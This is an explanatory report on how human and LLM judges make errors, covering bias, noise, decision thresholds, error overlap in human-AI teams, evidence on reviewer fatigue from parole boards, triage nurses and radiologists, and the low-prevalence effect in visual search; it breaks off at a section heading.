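# How People and Machines Err Differently in Judgement Tasks, and What This Means for Mixed Teams

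## When do two judges fail in complementary ways?

In a judgement task, someone must give a verdict, score or choice on a case that no simple rule settles. Examples include deciding whether a used car is worth its price, reading a chest scan, grading an essay and refereeing a scientific paper. People expect two competent judges to differ somewhat on such cases, but only within limits. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, with Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, uses this expectation of limited disagreement to distinguish judgement from both arithmetic and taste, as Hai-Jew (2023) explains in *Book review*, which covers their 2021 book on errors of judgement.

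Much of the argument for mixed teams rests on the hope that people and programs make different mistakes, so that each can catch what the other misses. Whether this works depends on how often both get the same case wrong, and on what the team does when they disagree.

### How a program acts as a judge

A machine judge is a program that gives verdicts in a judgement task, such as a language-learning app that marks a learner's paragraph. Unless stated otherwise, the term here means a large language model (LLM), a program that has learned from vast amounts of writing to produce text in reply to a written prompt.

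*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) defines two common ways to use an LLM as a judge. In single-output grading, also called pointwise scoring, the model follows instructions in the prompt to rate one answer, say 7 out of 10. In pairwise comparison, the model receives two answers and returns the better one or a tie. Developers use pairwise comparison to collect preferences for training other models. According to *RealMath-Eval* (2026), pointwise scoring suits rubric-based grading and feedback to students because each mark has to make sense on its own.

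Asking judges to mark answers rather than compare them directly can change the conclusion. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, gave two OpenAI models 29 pairs of good, closely matched answers and repeated every judgement 50 times. On a ten-point scale, the average marks for the two answers in a pair differed by only 0.19 points with one model and 0.36 with the other. The models still picked winners when asked to compare the same answers directly.

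### Bias, noise and threshold

In *Sounding the alarm on system noise* (McKinsey Quarterly), Kahneman and Sibony use estimates of how long a kitchen renovation will take to explain two kinds of error. Everyone guesses too low, and the average shortfall is the bias. The guesses also differ from one another, and this variation is the noise. More generally, bias is error that leans the same way across cases, so repeating the judgement does not remove it. Noise is unwanted scatter between judgements of the same case, and averaging reduces it (the mathematics appears with the evidence on pooling).

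The mean squared error equals the bias squared plus the noise squared. Suppose three people guess 3, 4 and 5 weeks for a kitchen that takes 6. Their errors are −3, −2 and −1, so the mean squared error is 14/3, or about 4.67. The bias is −2, which contributes 4. The noise, which is the spread of the guesses around their own average, contributes the other 0.67. Noise can be far larger than that. *Noise* cites a study of criminal sentencing in which the average sentence was seven years and two randomly chosen judges differed by 3.5 years on average.

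In 2021 Kahneman and Sibony expected algorithms to eliminate noise, since a fixed formula returns the same output for the same input. LLM judges can give different outputs for the same input, because they normally choose their words partly at random. In Yagubyan's experiment, an average of 13.6% of repeated comparisons went against the judge's own majority verdict. This figure is better evidence that machine noise exists than of its present size, because the answers were closely matched, which made flips more likely than in ordinary use, and both judges were small models that newer ones have long surpassed. One of the two models also favoured the answer in first position, which won the majority of trials on 21 of the 29 pairs.

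A threshold is how much evidence a judge requires before saying "yes". Two parents may be equally good at telling a cold from something worse, yet one calls the doctor at the first cough while the other waits for a fever. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, set out the standard account, signal detection theory. Cases that contain the target give the judge more evidence on average than cases that do not, but the two ranges overlap. Wherever the judge sets the threshold, some cases with the target will fall below it (misses) or some without the target will fall above it (false alarms). The distance between the two averages, written d′, measures how well the judge tells the two kinds of case apart.

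A reviewer who starts missing more targets may have become worse at telling cases apart, or may just need more evidence before flagging one. False alarms help separate these explanations, because they rise when skill falls and drop when the threshold goes up. Radiologists, for example, vary widely in how often they diagnose pneumonia. Economists had usually attributed such differences to preferences, or roughly where each doctor sets the threshold. Gentzkow, Chan and Yu (2021), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, developed a method that also allows for differences in skill.

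### Four possible outcomes

Suppose a person and a machine separately judge the same 100 items, and someone then learns the right answers. Each item falls into one of four cells, depending on whether the person was right and whether the machine was right. The numbers are invented.

| | Machine right | Machine wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Human right | 60 | 10 |
| Human wrong | 20 | 10 |

If a human and a machine judge the same 100 items, they might both be right on 60, only the human on 10, only the machine on 20, and neither on the last 10. The human then scores 70 and the machine 80. A selector that picks the right answer whenever either judge has it would score 90, because it fails only on the 10 items that both get wrong. This score is called the oracle accuracy, and it is the upper limit on what anyone can achieve by choosing between the two answers.

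Choosing between the judges can therefore add at most 10 points to the better judge's score, which is the size of the smaller "only" cell. The machine's 80 already includes the 20 items that only the machine gets right, so the only possible gain comes from the 10 that only the human gets right. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, call those 10 the opportunity and the 20 the risk, because switching from the machine's answer to the human's corrects an error on each of the 10 and creates one on each of the 20.

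Ten shared errors may sound like a lot or a little. The natural yardstick is chance. If the two judges erred independently, both would be wrong on 30% of 20% of the items, which is 6. The example has 4 more than that. The error correlation puts this excess on a common scale. Its usual form is the phi coefficient, which is the ordinary correlation between two columns of right-or-wrong marks:

phi = (share both wrong − product of the two error rates) / √(0.3 × 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.8)

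With these numbers, the formula gives (0.10 − 0.06) / 0.183, or about 0.22. Zero means the errors overlap as much as expected by chance, while positive values mean they overlap more than that and negative values mean they overlap less.

Keeping the two scores at 70 and 80 and varying only the overlap shows how much depends on it.

| Both wrong | Only human right | Only machine right | Both right | Oracle accuracy | Phi |
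|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 30 | 50 | 100 | −0.33 |
| 6 | 14 | 24 | 56 | 94 | 0 |
| 10 | 10 | 20 | 60 | 90 | 0.22 |
| 20 | 0 | 10 | 70 | 80 | 0.76 |

Each additional shared error removes one possible correction. In the bottom row, the human makes every error the machine makes, so the human cannot correct any of them. Phi still reaches only 0.76, because two judges with different error rates cannot make identical sets of errors. It is therefore hard to compare phi from one pair of judges with phi from a pair whose scores are very different, and the four cells are more informative than phi alone.

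Two judges can also have a positive phi without reasoning alike. Some items, such as a blurred scan or a badly worded question, are hard for everyone, and that alone makes judges tend to err on the same items.

Two details of real studies complicate the table. First, the "human" is often a committee. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) found that the majority answer of its human raters was right on 49.9% of items, compared with 43.5% for single raters, so a committee's row may overstate what one reviewer would contribute. Second, when a question has more than two possible answers, two judges can both be wrong and still disagree, which at least gives a warning, so the dangerous case is when both give the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, on one set of multiple-choice questions, pairs of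 models that both erred chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with the one-third expected from random picking.

### A weaker judge can be the better partner

Suppose the machine's owner could add either the human, who scores 70, or a second machine, which scores 80 but makes mostly the same errors as the first. Both machines are right on 75 items, each alone is right on 5, and both are wrong on 15. Phi is then about 0.69, and the oracle accuracy is 85, against 90 with the human. The human could correct twice as many of the first machine's errors as the second machine could, despite scoring ten points lower.

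Real judges can follow this pattern. Shi and colleagues measured a phi of 0.41 between human committees and a model, and 0.60 between two models. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) compared experts with a pair of specially trained models on 89 research pitches. A majority of experts judged 37 pitches correctly and the models judged 56 correctly, but the experts were right on 13 of the 33 that the models got wrong.

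Oracle accuracy counts lucky hits along with real knowledge. If a coin replaced the human in the invented example and all the questions were yes-or-no, the coin would be right on about half of the machine's 20 errors. Oracle accuracy would again be about 90, even though the coin's answers are random. A partner's value depends on whether anyone can tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

### Knowing whom to believe

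In the original example, the person and the machine disagree on 30 items. Siding with the machine every time gets 20 of them right, for a team total of 80 correct answers. Choosing by coin toss gets about 15 right and lowers the total to about 75. To beat the machine alone, the team must choose the right answer in more than 20 of the 30 disagreements, or more than two-thirds of them. A rule that sides with the person on 12 of these items, correcting 6 machine errors but replacing 6 correct answers with wrong ones, leaves the total at 80.

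With the coin as partner the task is harder still, because the same 10 corrections lie among 50 disagreements.

The usual method is to accept the machine's answer when its confidence score is high and turn to the human otherwise. This works only if the machine's confidence is lower when it is wrong. Xu and colleagues found that their model's confidence had much the same distribution for right and wrong answers. People were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of all items, but selecting answers by confidence raised accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.3%.

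A majority vote can also miss answers that some members get right. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but the majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. The paper treats the difference between 98.4% and 84.3% as knowledge that the group has but cannot recover. This overstates what the group knows, because fifteen attempts at a multiple-choice question will often include the right option by luck.

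A difference in threshold can also make two judges seem more complementary than they are. Suppose two readers see exactly the same evidence in every scan, but one is strict and the other lenient. They disagree on the scans whose evidence falls between their two thresholds. The lenient reader is right on those that contain a tumour and the strict reader on the rest, so both "only" cells fill up and the oracle accuracy rises above either reader's score. But on every one of these scans, the lenient reader says "yes" and the strict reader says "no". A selector who has only the verdicts can't tell the scans apart, so they must side with the same reader throughout and get that reader's score. To improve on this, the selector needs further evidence, or at least one judge has to see or know something that the other does not.

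Two judges are complementary, in the strict sense, when they do better together than either would alone. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) applies this standard to a mathematical model of a person who receives a machine's advice, and finds that complementarity is possible only if their information does not overlap too much. Beyond that point, the person mistakes shared information for new evidence, and counting it twice does more harm than the advice does good.

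### When the right answer is itself a human judgement

Comparing two judges' errors requires knowing the right answer. Sometimes it can be established independently, as when a biopsy follows a scan or an experimenter plants an error for reviewers to find. There is no such check for essay quality, toxicity or the clarity of a summary, so researchers usually collect several human ratings, take the majority or median as the right answer, and count every departure from it as a mistake.

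He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, call this the ground-truth illusion. They re-examined three sets of human ratings from software engineering, which covered code summaries, the short notes programmers attach to a change, and code readability. On every criterion, raters lacked strong agreement on more than a third of the items. For readability, agreement was 0.23 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

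Pooling can also make a machine look better than people. Studies commonly compare the machine's agreement with the pooled rating to the raters' agreement with one another. Because pooling removes much of the noise in individual ratings, the machine is compared with a steadier standard than the humans are. He and colleagues instead held out each rater in turn and compared that person with the median of the others. On this test, the best machine judges from the original studies fell below the human level overall in all three collections, and three newer models (Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) brought no consistent improvement. When the researchers put a human in the machine's place on disputed code summaries, that person showed the same apparent superiority over the panel, which came from selecting items on which that panel disagreed.

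A bias that the raters share does more damage, because it moves items between the cells. If the consensus repeats the human's mistake on 8 of the 20 items that only the machine gets right, those 8 count as human successes and machine failures. The human's score rises from 70 to 78 and the machine's falls from 80 to 72, although neither has changed an answer. Some of what researchers record as machine bias may therefore be human bias, so *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats the gap between human and machine ratings as a difference to explain, not necessarily as the machine's error.

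Better reference labels reduce the problem but don't remove it. Shi and colleagues accepted only data sets with at least 90% correct labels, and human committees were right and the model wrong on 12.7% of the items in their collection. If 10% of the labels were wrong, the most their rule allowed, those errors could account for a good part of that 12.7%. Noise is easier to measure because it requires only repeated judgements of the same case, not a true answer.

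Some items have more than one defensible answer, but a rater who must choose one cannot show this. Guerdan and colleagues propose letting raters mark every answer they find reasonable. They tested this on ratings of toxic comments, with five commercial LLMs as candidate judges. The standard method, which compares models with a single label, selected a model that performed 34% worse than the one they chose after allowing for multiple reasonable answers.

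## Do human reviewers get worse as they tire?

"Reviewer fatigue" covers three ideas. Decision fatigue is the proposed worsening of decisions after many earlier ones, as when a shopper who has compared sofas all afternoon takes whichever one the salesman suggests. The vigilance decrement is a fall in the detection of targets as a watching or searching task goes on, and in the classic experiments it appears after about half an hour. Ordinary tiredness comes from long hours or a night without sleep. The remedies differ, since meal breaks might cure decision fatigue but would do little for a radiologist who has been awake since yesterday.

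### The parole study

The best-known evidence for decision fatigue comes from Israeli parole boards. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) analysed 1,112 rulings, mostly on parole requests, that eight judges made over 50 days. Each judge heard 14 to 35 cases a day, at about six minutes each, in sessions separated by a late-morning snack and lunch. The judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of each session and nearly none by the end. After each food break, the share returned to about 65%.

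Danziger and colleagues suggested that repeated decisions wear judges down, so that they fall back on the easy option of refusing a prisoner's request. Refusals did take less work, averaging 5.2 minutes against 7.4 for favourable rulings, with written verdicts about half as long. All eight judges ruled favourably more often early in a session than late, and the pattern remained after the researchers allowed for the severity of the crime, earlier prison terms, time served and whether a rehabilitation programme was available. However, the researchers did not measure tiredness itself and could not separate the effect of food from the effect of rest.

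The famous drop to zero also depends on which cases one counts. The graph covers the first 95% of cases in each session, but sessions varied in length, so only a few long ones supply its last points. The researchers report in their supplement that the fall is about 45 points, not 65, when they include only the first 80%.

Fatigue explains the pattern only if late cases are no weaker than early ones. Danziger and colleagues argued that late cases were not weaker, because the order depended on when the lawyers arrived and the judge knew nothing about the next case. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard disputed this in a published letter, after interviewing participants in the hearings. *Beware the Lure of Narratives* (Chatziathanasiou, 2022) sets out their objections. The boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and usually left prisoners without a lawyer until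 the end of the session. These prisoners win less often, so approvals would fall late in a session even if the judge never tired. Lawyers with several clients may also have started with the strongest case.

The original researchers replied that the downward trend remained when they added legal representation to their model. They also said that the order of cases did not depend on the prison, and that too few lawyers had several clients to affect the result. Chatziathanasiou finds the reply inconclusive because the data on prisons covered only five of the 50 days. Although the dispute is mainly about the size of the effect, the reply also left out how much the effect shrank once the model included representation.

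In *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, Glöckner (2016) showed that a judge who never tires could produce much of the same pattern. The simulation uses 10,000 cases in random order. Of these, 36% are favourable, as in the real data, and the favourable cases take longer on average. The judge works for about an hour at a time. If the next case would run past the limit, the judge takes a break and hears that case first in the next session.

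Suppose five minutes remain. Only 12% of favourable cases are short enough to fit, against 46% of unfavourable ones. Among the cases that the judge can still hear, the favourable share is therefore

(0.36 × 0.12) / (0.36 × 0.12 + 0.64 × 0.46) ≈ 0.13

or 13%, down from 36%. The longer cases wait until after the break, and because nearly half of them are favourable, the next session opens with a high approval rate. The judge doesn't need to know how any case will end. A rough guess at its length, perhaps from the thickness of the file, is enough.

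Danziger and colleagues maintain that judges had no such information about upcoming cases. Glöckner therefore also simulated a judge who lacks it and stops after the case that exceeds the time limit. That last case is more often a long, favourable one, so leaving out the final 5% of each session, as the original graph did, removes favourable rulings from the end. Together with a slight tendency for similar rulings to follow one another, this produced a fall of roughly 15 percentage points in favourable rulings without any fatigue or planning.

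Glöckner estimates that time management explains between 15 and 45 percentage points of the drop. The simulated approval rate started at about 45%, compared with the real 65%, so the simulation does not easily explain why judges approved so many requests first thing in the morning. Fatigue and prisoners without lawyers may each explain some of the rest. Nobody can work out how much each contributes, because the people who supplied the data did not allow the researchers to share it.

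The size of the effect is another reason to doubt that fatigue caused most of the fall in parole approvals. Glöckner converts the fall into a standardised difference of 1.96, or almost two standard deviations. When 23 laboratories jointly tested whether mental effort depletes self-control, the mechanism Danziger and colleagues had in mind, they found a difference of 0.04. It is hard to believe that the effect would be about fifty times larger in the courtroom. Even so, Chatziathanasiou found that writers on law regularly cite the "hungry judges" as a reason to bring AI into the courts, on the grounds that programs do not get hungry. The parole data are too uncertain to support that argument, and a program's verdicts may still drift.

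### Nurses on the telephone

Milder versions of the parole pattern have turned up elsewhere. In *Quantifying the cost of decision fatigue*, Baer and Schnall (2021) studied 26,501 decisions by a bank's credit officers on whether to ease the terms of business loans. For a typical application, the estimated chance of approval was about 36% before 11 a.m. and about 32% between 1 and 2 p.m. It recovered later in the afternoon and fell again after 5 p.m. They estimated that this cost the bank $509,023 for the month, because borrowers were more likely to repay if their terms were eased.

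A four-point effect is at least plausible. But the bank's system did not record breaks, so Baer and Schnall had to use time of day as a proxy for fatigue. They controlled for the risk factors in the bank's records, such as loan size and the company's credit rating. If midday applications were weaker in some way those records missed, the officers would have looked tired when they were not.

A change in reviewers' ratings over the day may reflect a change in the cases rather than fatigue. In *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) studied specialist nurses on a Swedish medical advice line, who use a five-level scale to rate how urgently each caller needs to see someone. The nurses gave the highest rating to 14.8% of callers at around eight in the morning, 19.3% at around six in the evening and 21.1% at around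 midnight. But people who ring at midnight differ from people who ring at eight in the morning, not least because the ordinary clinics are shut.

Andersson and colleagues avoided this problem by studying the hours when two shifts overlap. Between about one and five in the afternoon, nurses finishing the morning shift and nurses starting the afternoon shift take calls from the same queue, in close to random order. On average, the morning nurses had worked for 6.5 hours and handled 25.6 calls, compared with 0.6 hours and 4.2 calls for the afternoon nurses. Both groups heard the same mix of callers, so a difference in their ratings would point to fatigue. They also compared runs of at least five calls before and after a break of 8 to 40 minutes.

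The study was a registered report, which means that the journal accepted the plan before the researchers had access to the data. This guards against explaining the results as fatigue after the fact, which is possible with almost any pattern. For example, shorter calls could be taken as a sign that a tired nurse is cutting corners, and longer calls as a sign that the nurse is slowing down. Andersson and colleagues worked out their rules on 203,100 earlier judgements and then applied them to new calls.

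They derived two hypotheses from the idea that gathering information takes more effort when one is tired. Tired nurses would ask fewer questions and rely more on habit, so they would more often choose the rating they usually give for that type of call. Tired nurses would also give higher ratings on average, because sending a doubtful case to a doctor is safe and saves further questions.

Neither prediction came true. The last column of the table gives the Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the data are if fatigue has no effect than if it has the predicted effect.

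| What fatigue should raise | Comparison | Estimated effect | 95% interval | Bayes factor for no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use of the nurse's usual rating | End v start of shift | Odds × 1.07 | 0.94 to 1.20 | 67 |
| Use of the nurse's usual rating | Before v after a break | Odds × 0.91 | 0.77 to 1.06 | 26 |
| Urgency | End v start of shift | +0.05 standard deviations | −0.002 to 0.102 | 22 |
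| Urgency | Before v after a break | −0.04 standard deviations | −0.103 to 0.020 | 48 |

All four Bayes factors are above 22, but they overstate the evidence for "no effect". A Bayes factor compares "no effect" with a range of possible effects, and the researchers chose a range so wide that it gave serious weight to shifts of ten points on a scale with only five levels. Such a wide range gives little weight to small effects, so the comparison favours "no effect" almost automatically when the effect is small. If the range were scaled to 0.20 standard deviations, the effect the study aimed to detect, the Bayes factor for urgency at the end of the shift would be close to 1.

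The intervals are a safer guide, and they are consistent with a rise in urgency of at most a tenth of a standard deviation, or about a seventh of one level on the scale. The researchers were looking for an effect twice that size, which was itself half the effect an earlier study had found among orthopaedic surgeons. So there may be a small effect, but nothing close to the steep drop found among parole judges.

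The researchers didn't ask the nurses how tired they felt, and a decision-support system guides the nurses through each call, which may protect them from lapses. More importantly, the researchers measured whether ratings leaned towards habit or caution, not whether they were right. A nurse could become less accurate while keeping the same average and choosing the usual rating just as often.

### An hour or two of mammograms

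Accuracy can be measured only on tasks where the correct answer eventually becomes known. Breast screening is one such task. It also resembles the work in which psychologists first described the vigilance decrement, a decline in performance during long periods of watching. In the Second World War, radar operators missed more submarines and aircraft after 30 to 45 minutes on watch. The psychologist Norman Mackworth then had air force observers watch a clock hand for two hours and report whenever it jumped two steps instead of one. They performed worse after half an hour, and Mackworth recommended turns of no more than 30 minutes. Rules for airport baggage screeners still require a break every 20 to 30 minutes.

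In England, two readers separately examine each woman's mammograms (breast x-rays) in batches of about 35 women. If both readers tire and work through the batch in the same order, neither will be fully attentive for the last women. Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, tested an easy remedy in a randomised trial with 1,194,147 women at 46 centres. For half the batches, one reader went through the list backwards, so that the two readers would be fresh for different women.

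Having the two readers work in opposite orders made no difference. They found cancer in 0.88% of women, compared with 0.87% when they worked in the same order, and they disagreed with each other about equally often in both groups. At most centres the second reader could look up the first one's decision, which might have hidden an effect, but the result was the same at the 16 centres that prevented this.

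The remedy had nothing to fix because single readers' odds of finding a cancer were almost the same at the fortieth case as at the first (a ratio of 0.987, with an interval from 0.93 to 1.05). Their recall rate, the share of women they wanted to call back for further tests, fell from 6.4% to 4.6%.

A batch takes only 20 to 30 minutes to read, so the decrement might not have had time to appear. In *Fatigue and Vigilance in Medical Experts Detecting Breast Cancer* (2024), Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues followed the trial's 360 readers through longer sessions, treating consecutive batches as one session unless the reader took a break of 20 minutes or more between them. They also counted cancers diagnosed in the three years after screening, which gave them a record of what the readers had missed.

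| Women examined since the last break | Recall rate |
|---|---|
| Start | 4.66% |
| 40th | 3.99% |
| 100th | 3.69% |
| 200th | 3.24% |

These rates start lower than the trial's 6.4% partly because the follow-up divides sessions differently and leaves out each session's first case. In a programme that screens two million women a year, the difference between the top and bottom rows comes to 28,400 recalls. The readers also sped up, from 74 seconds per woman to 55. Sensitivity, the share of cancers they caught, did not change significantly.

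The British result was not significant, but it is compatible with a small fall in cancer detection. For every five further women, the odds of finding a cancer were 0.998 times as high (interval 0.994 to 1.0008). Over 100 women, that compounds to a fall of about 4%, with an interval from an 11% fall to a 2% rise. A Norwegian study of 610,104 women, which the follow-up presents as a partial contrast, found that detected cancers fell significantly, by 5%, over the first 100 cases, while false alarms fell by 19%. The British recall rate fell by 21% over the same stretch. The two countries' results are therefore closer than the words "decrement" and "no decrement" suggest. Readers probably miss a few cancers as a long session goes on, but they spare a much larger number of healthy women a needless recall.

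The change over a session looks more like a shift in threshold than a loss of skill. British readers start by recalling women with very faint signs, nearly all of whom are healthy, so they miss few extra cancers when they become stricter. Their recall rate fell from about 5% at the start of the working day to about 3.5% by the 200th woman. A break of 20 minutes or more brought it back to 4.7% but did not help readers find more cancers, as a rest should have done if their attention had been fading. The rate also fell among readers who took the list in reverse order, so differences between the women did not cause the decline.

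Differences between the laboratory tasks and mammogram reading may explain why 70 years of laboratory work pointed the wrong way. In Mackworth's clock test, an observer who looked away when the hand jumped could not see the signal again, whereas a mammogram stays on the screen until the reader is done with it. Mammogram readers also choose their own pace and breaks. A study of 22 airport baggage screeners suggests that pace matters, since their performance fell over time mainly when the bags came fast. Approving an AI agent's actions one after another may be more like screening baggage than reading mammograms.

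Experiments with real x-rays differ from the clinic in other ways. *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time* (Taylor-Phillips et al., 2015) re-examined experiments with image sets full of abnormalities, such as 100 chest x-rays, half of which showed a nodule. In screening, fewer than one woman in a hundred has cancer, and this rarity itself causes reviewers to miss some cancers, early in the session as well as late. Volunteers in an experiment also know that no patient will suffer if they miss something.

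Few other tests have been done in real workplaces. Sixteen radar operators watched live air traffic with simulated signals mixed in, and their performance did not decline over time. Baggage screeners who could work for up to an hour, stopping when they chose, caught as many fake threats as colleagues on 20-minute turns. The follow-up paper concludes that screening programmes should let readers work through long sessions without interruption if they wish. That is reasonable for mammography, but the readers in these data chose when to stop, and those who felt sharp may have carried on longer. Nobody has yet randomly assigned readers to long and short sessions.

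### Long days and night shifts

Radiologists may still read less accurately at the end of a night shift than when fresh in the morning. Studies of whole shifts often measure accuracy by the area under the curve. For fractures, this is the probability that a reader finds a randomly chosen x-ray with a fracture more suspicious than a randomly chosen one without, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The area depends only on how well the reader ranks the images, so it doesn't change if the reader merely becomes stricter. A fall means that the reader has become worse at telling the cases apart.

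A working day seems to make radiologists slightly less accurate on subtle findings, with a larger effect on beginners than on experts, and to have no measurable effect on obvious ones. *Fatigue in radiology* (Taylor-Phillips and Stinton, 2019) reviews the main experiments. Elizabeth Krupinski and colleagues had 40 readers look for fractures in 60 cases before and after a day of ordinary clinical work. Their area under the ROC curve, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, fell from 0.885 to 0.852. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* reports that detection declined more among residents (doctors still in training). When the task was finding lung nodules, residents' scores fell from 79% to 75%, while those of fully qualified radiologists did not fall. With major fractures in badly injured patients, 20 radiologists who had worked eight hours did as well as 20 rested ones,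 at 0.945 and 0.944.

Performance drops more after a night shift. In an experiment by Tarek Hanna and colleagues, 12 radiologists scored 0.926 in the daytime and 0.806 after working overnight. *Challenges of after-hours pediatric imaging* (Aquino, Shah and Kaplan, 2025) reports that the radiologists spent 36 seconds on each case after the night shift, compared with 25 after a day shift. The mammography readers, by contrast, had sped up and kept nearly all of their detections. The exact size of the drop after a night shift is uncertain because the experiment had only 12 people reading 20 x-rays each.

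Hospital records show a smaller effect. Researchers usually count major discrepancies, which are disagreements with a later reading that could affect the patient's care. Among ten residents on shifts of more than ten hours, the rate was 2% in the last two hours and 1% earlier. A study of 2.9 million examinations found more major discrepancies during longer shifts and under heavier workloads, with errors peaking 10 to 12 hours into the shift. Another comparison that Aquino and colleagues cite found rates of 0.13% by day and 0.14% overnight for ordinary x-rays, ultrasound and CT scans, or one extra discrepancy in 10,000 examinations. For MRI and CT scans of blood vessels, the rates were 0.15% and 0.23%, or eight extra in 10,000.

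Some records show no night effect. At one group of pediatric radiologists, colleagues flagged the fewest errors in reports from between 10 p.m. and 7 a.m., although each radiologist handled the most examinations per hour then. *Discrepancies between Radiology Specialists and Residents in Fracture Detection from Musculoskeletal Radiographs* (Huhtanen et al., 2023) found no significant overall rise on evening or night shifts, though the residents did make more errors at night. People who choose night work may tolerate it better. Patients who arrive at night also differ from daytime patients and, unlike the Swedish callers, are not assigned to tired or rested readers by chance. Discrepancy rates also miss any error that the second reader repeats.

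Even with these doubts, tiredness from long and overnight shifts is the best supported of the three ideas, because the experiments show a loss of skill and most of the hospital records are broadly consistent with this. Tiredness adds about one major discrepancy per 10,000 examinations on an ordinary night, and about one per 100 at the end of a resident's very long shift. For reviewers who set their own pace, employers therefore have better reason to limit shift length and keep subtle cases out of the last hours than to impose a break every 20 minutes.

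## Why do people miss what they rarely see?

Even rested, willing reviewers miss targets more often when targets are rare. This is called the prevalence effect, where prevalence is the share of cases that contain a target. In 2005, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search images in a simulated airport baggage screening task. The volunteers missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did (described in Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025, *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*). Lapses of attention don't explain this well, because in most such experiments the image stays on the screen until the volunteer answers.

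People are also more likely to miss a particular kind of target when that kind is rare. In a baggage-screening game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the illegal items that turned up more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that turned up less than 0.15% of the time. Some of the gap may come from lack of practice, since players had hardly ever seen the rarest items.

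### Old mammograms in a working clinic

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, looked for the effect among experts at work. Over nine months, they added 100 old mammograms, 50 with cancer and 50 without, one by one to the ordinary work of 14 breast radiologists, using fictitious patient names. This raised the share of cancers from about 0.3% to about 1%, and none of the radiologists reported recognising an inserted case. Nine months after that, six of the 14 read all 100 mammograms in a session of about three hours, so half of the cases they saw had cancer.

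| | Ordinary work (about 1% cancer) | Special session (50% cancer) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| False alarms | 20% | 27% |

The difference in misses was statistically significant, but the difference in false alarms was not. Of the 15 cancers the radiologists missed in ordinary work, all six readers found seven in the special session, and at least one found each of the other eight. The cancers were therefore visible to people with the same training.

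Fifty cancers, each read once, give only a rough estimate of the clinical miss rate (the 95% interval runs from about 19% to 44%). Rarity was also not the only difference between the two settings. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should have been higher with apparently real patients, which would have reduced misses in the clinic. But false alarms in the special session sent no woman for a biopsy, so readers had less reason to avoid them. A test that varied only rarity is hard to arrange, because radiologists would notice if cancers suddenly became common in their clinic, and a laboratory session with cancer in 1% of cases would require thousands of normal mammograms.

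The effect does not always appear. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports no rise in misses for rare lesions, even among novices, possibly because the task was easy.

### A stricter threshold and a shorter search

A reviewer has to decide whether something looks suspicious enough to report and when to stop looking. When targets are rare, people demand more evidence before they say "yes" and give up sooner if they have found nothing. Both changes lead them to miss more targets. The stricter threshold also prevents some false alarms, while stopping early mostly saves time.

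Eye tracking can show whether people never looked at a target or looked at it and still missed it. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched 24 letter-like shapes for either of two rare targets. They missed 32% of the targets, and in more than half of those misses they never looked at the target. In radiology, more than a third of missed cancers come from such incomplete searches, according to *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*.

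In *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Peltier and Becker (2017) tested 141 students on a search where 10% of displays held a target. Students who spent longer on the displays without a target tended to be more accurate (r = 0.79).

### The best threshold for a rare target

Some of the shift in threshold is a sensible response to rarity. Suppose that d′, the distance between the average evidence from cases with and without a target, is two standard deviations. A judge who wants to make as few errors as possible, counting a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, should set the threshold at

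d′/2 + ln((1 − p)/p) / d′

where p is the prevalence and the threshold is the distance, in standard deviations, above the average case without a target. At 50% the second term is zero. As targets become rarer it grows, because doubtful evidence is then more likely to come from a harmless case.

| Prevalence | Best threshold | Targets missed | False alarms among the other cases |
|---|---|---|---|
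| 50% | 1.0 | 16% | 16% |
| 10% | 2.1 | 54% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 3.3 | 90% | 0.05% |

A judge can make fewer errors overall by missing 90% of targets. Among 10,000 cases with 100 targets, a judge who kept the threshold at 1.0 would miss 16 targets and raise about 1,570 false alarms. Moving the threshold to 3.3 would give 90 misses and about 5 false alarms, or 95 errors in all. A judge who said "no" every time, without looking, would make 100 errors.

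A missed cancer is far worse than a needless second scan, so it is a mistake to treat the two errors as equal. If a miss is k times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold falls by ln(k)/d′. When k is 99, the best threshold at 1% prevalence returns to 1.0, the same threshold that minimises the number of errors at 50% prevalence.

People shift their threshold much less than the error-minimising judge does. The rates that Evans and colleagues found imply that the radiologists' threshold moved by about 0.4 standard deviations between the special session and the clinic. An error-minimiser with the skill they showed in the session would have moved it by about 2.6. Equal concern about missed cancers in both settings would not explain the difference, because it would lower the threshold by the same amount at both prevalences. Greater concern about misses with real patients than in the session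 could explain some of it. The same rates imply that d′ also fell, from about 1.8 in the session to 1.4 in the clinic.

### Feedback makes the shift larger

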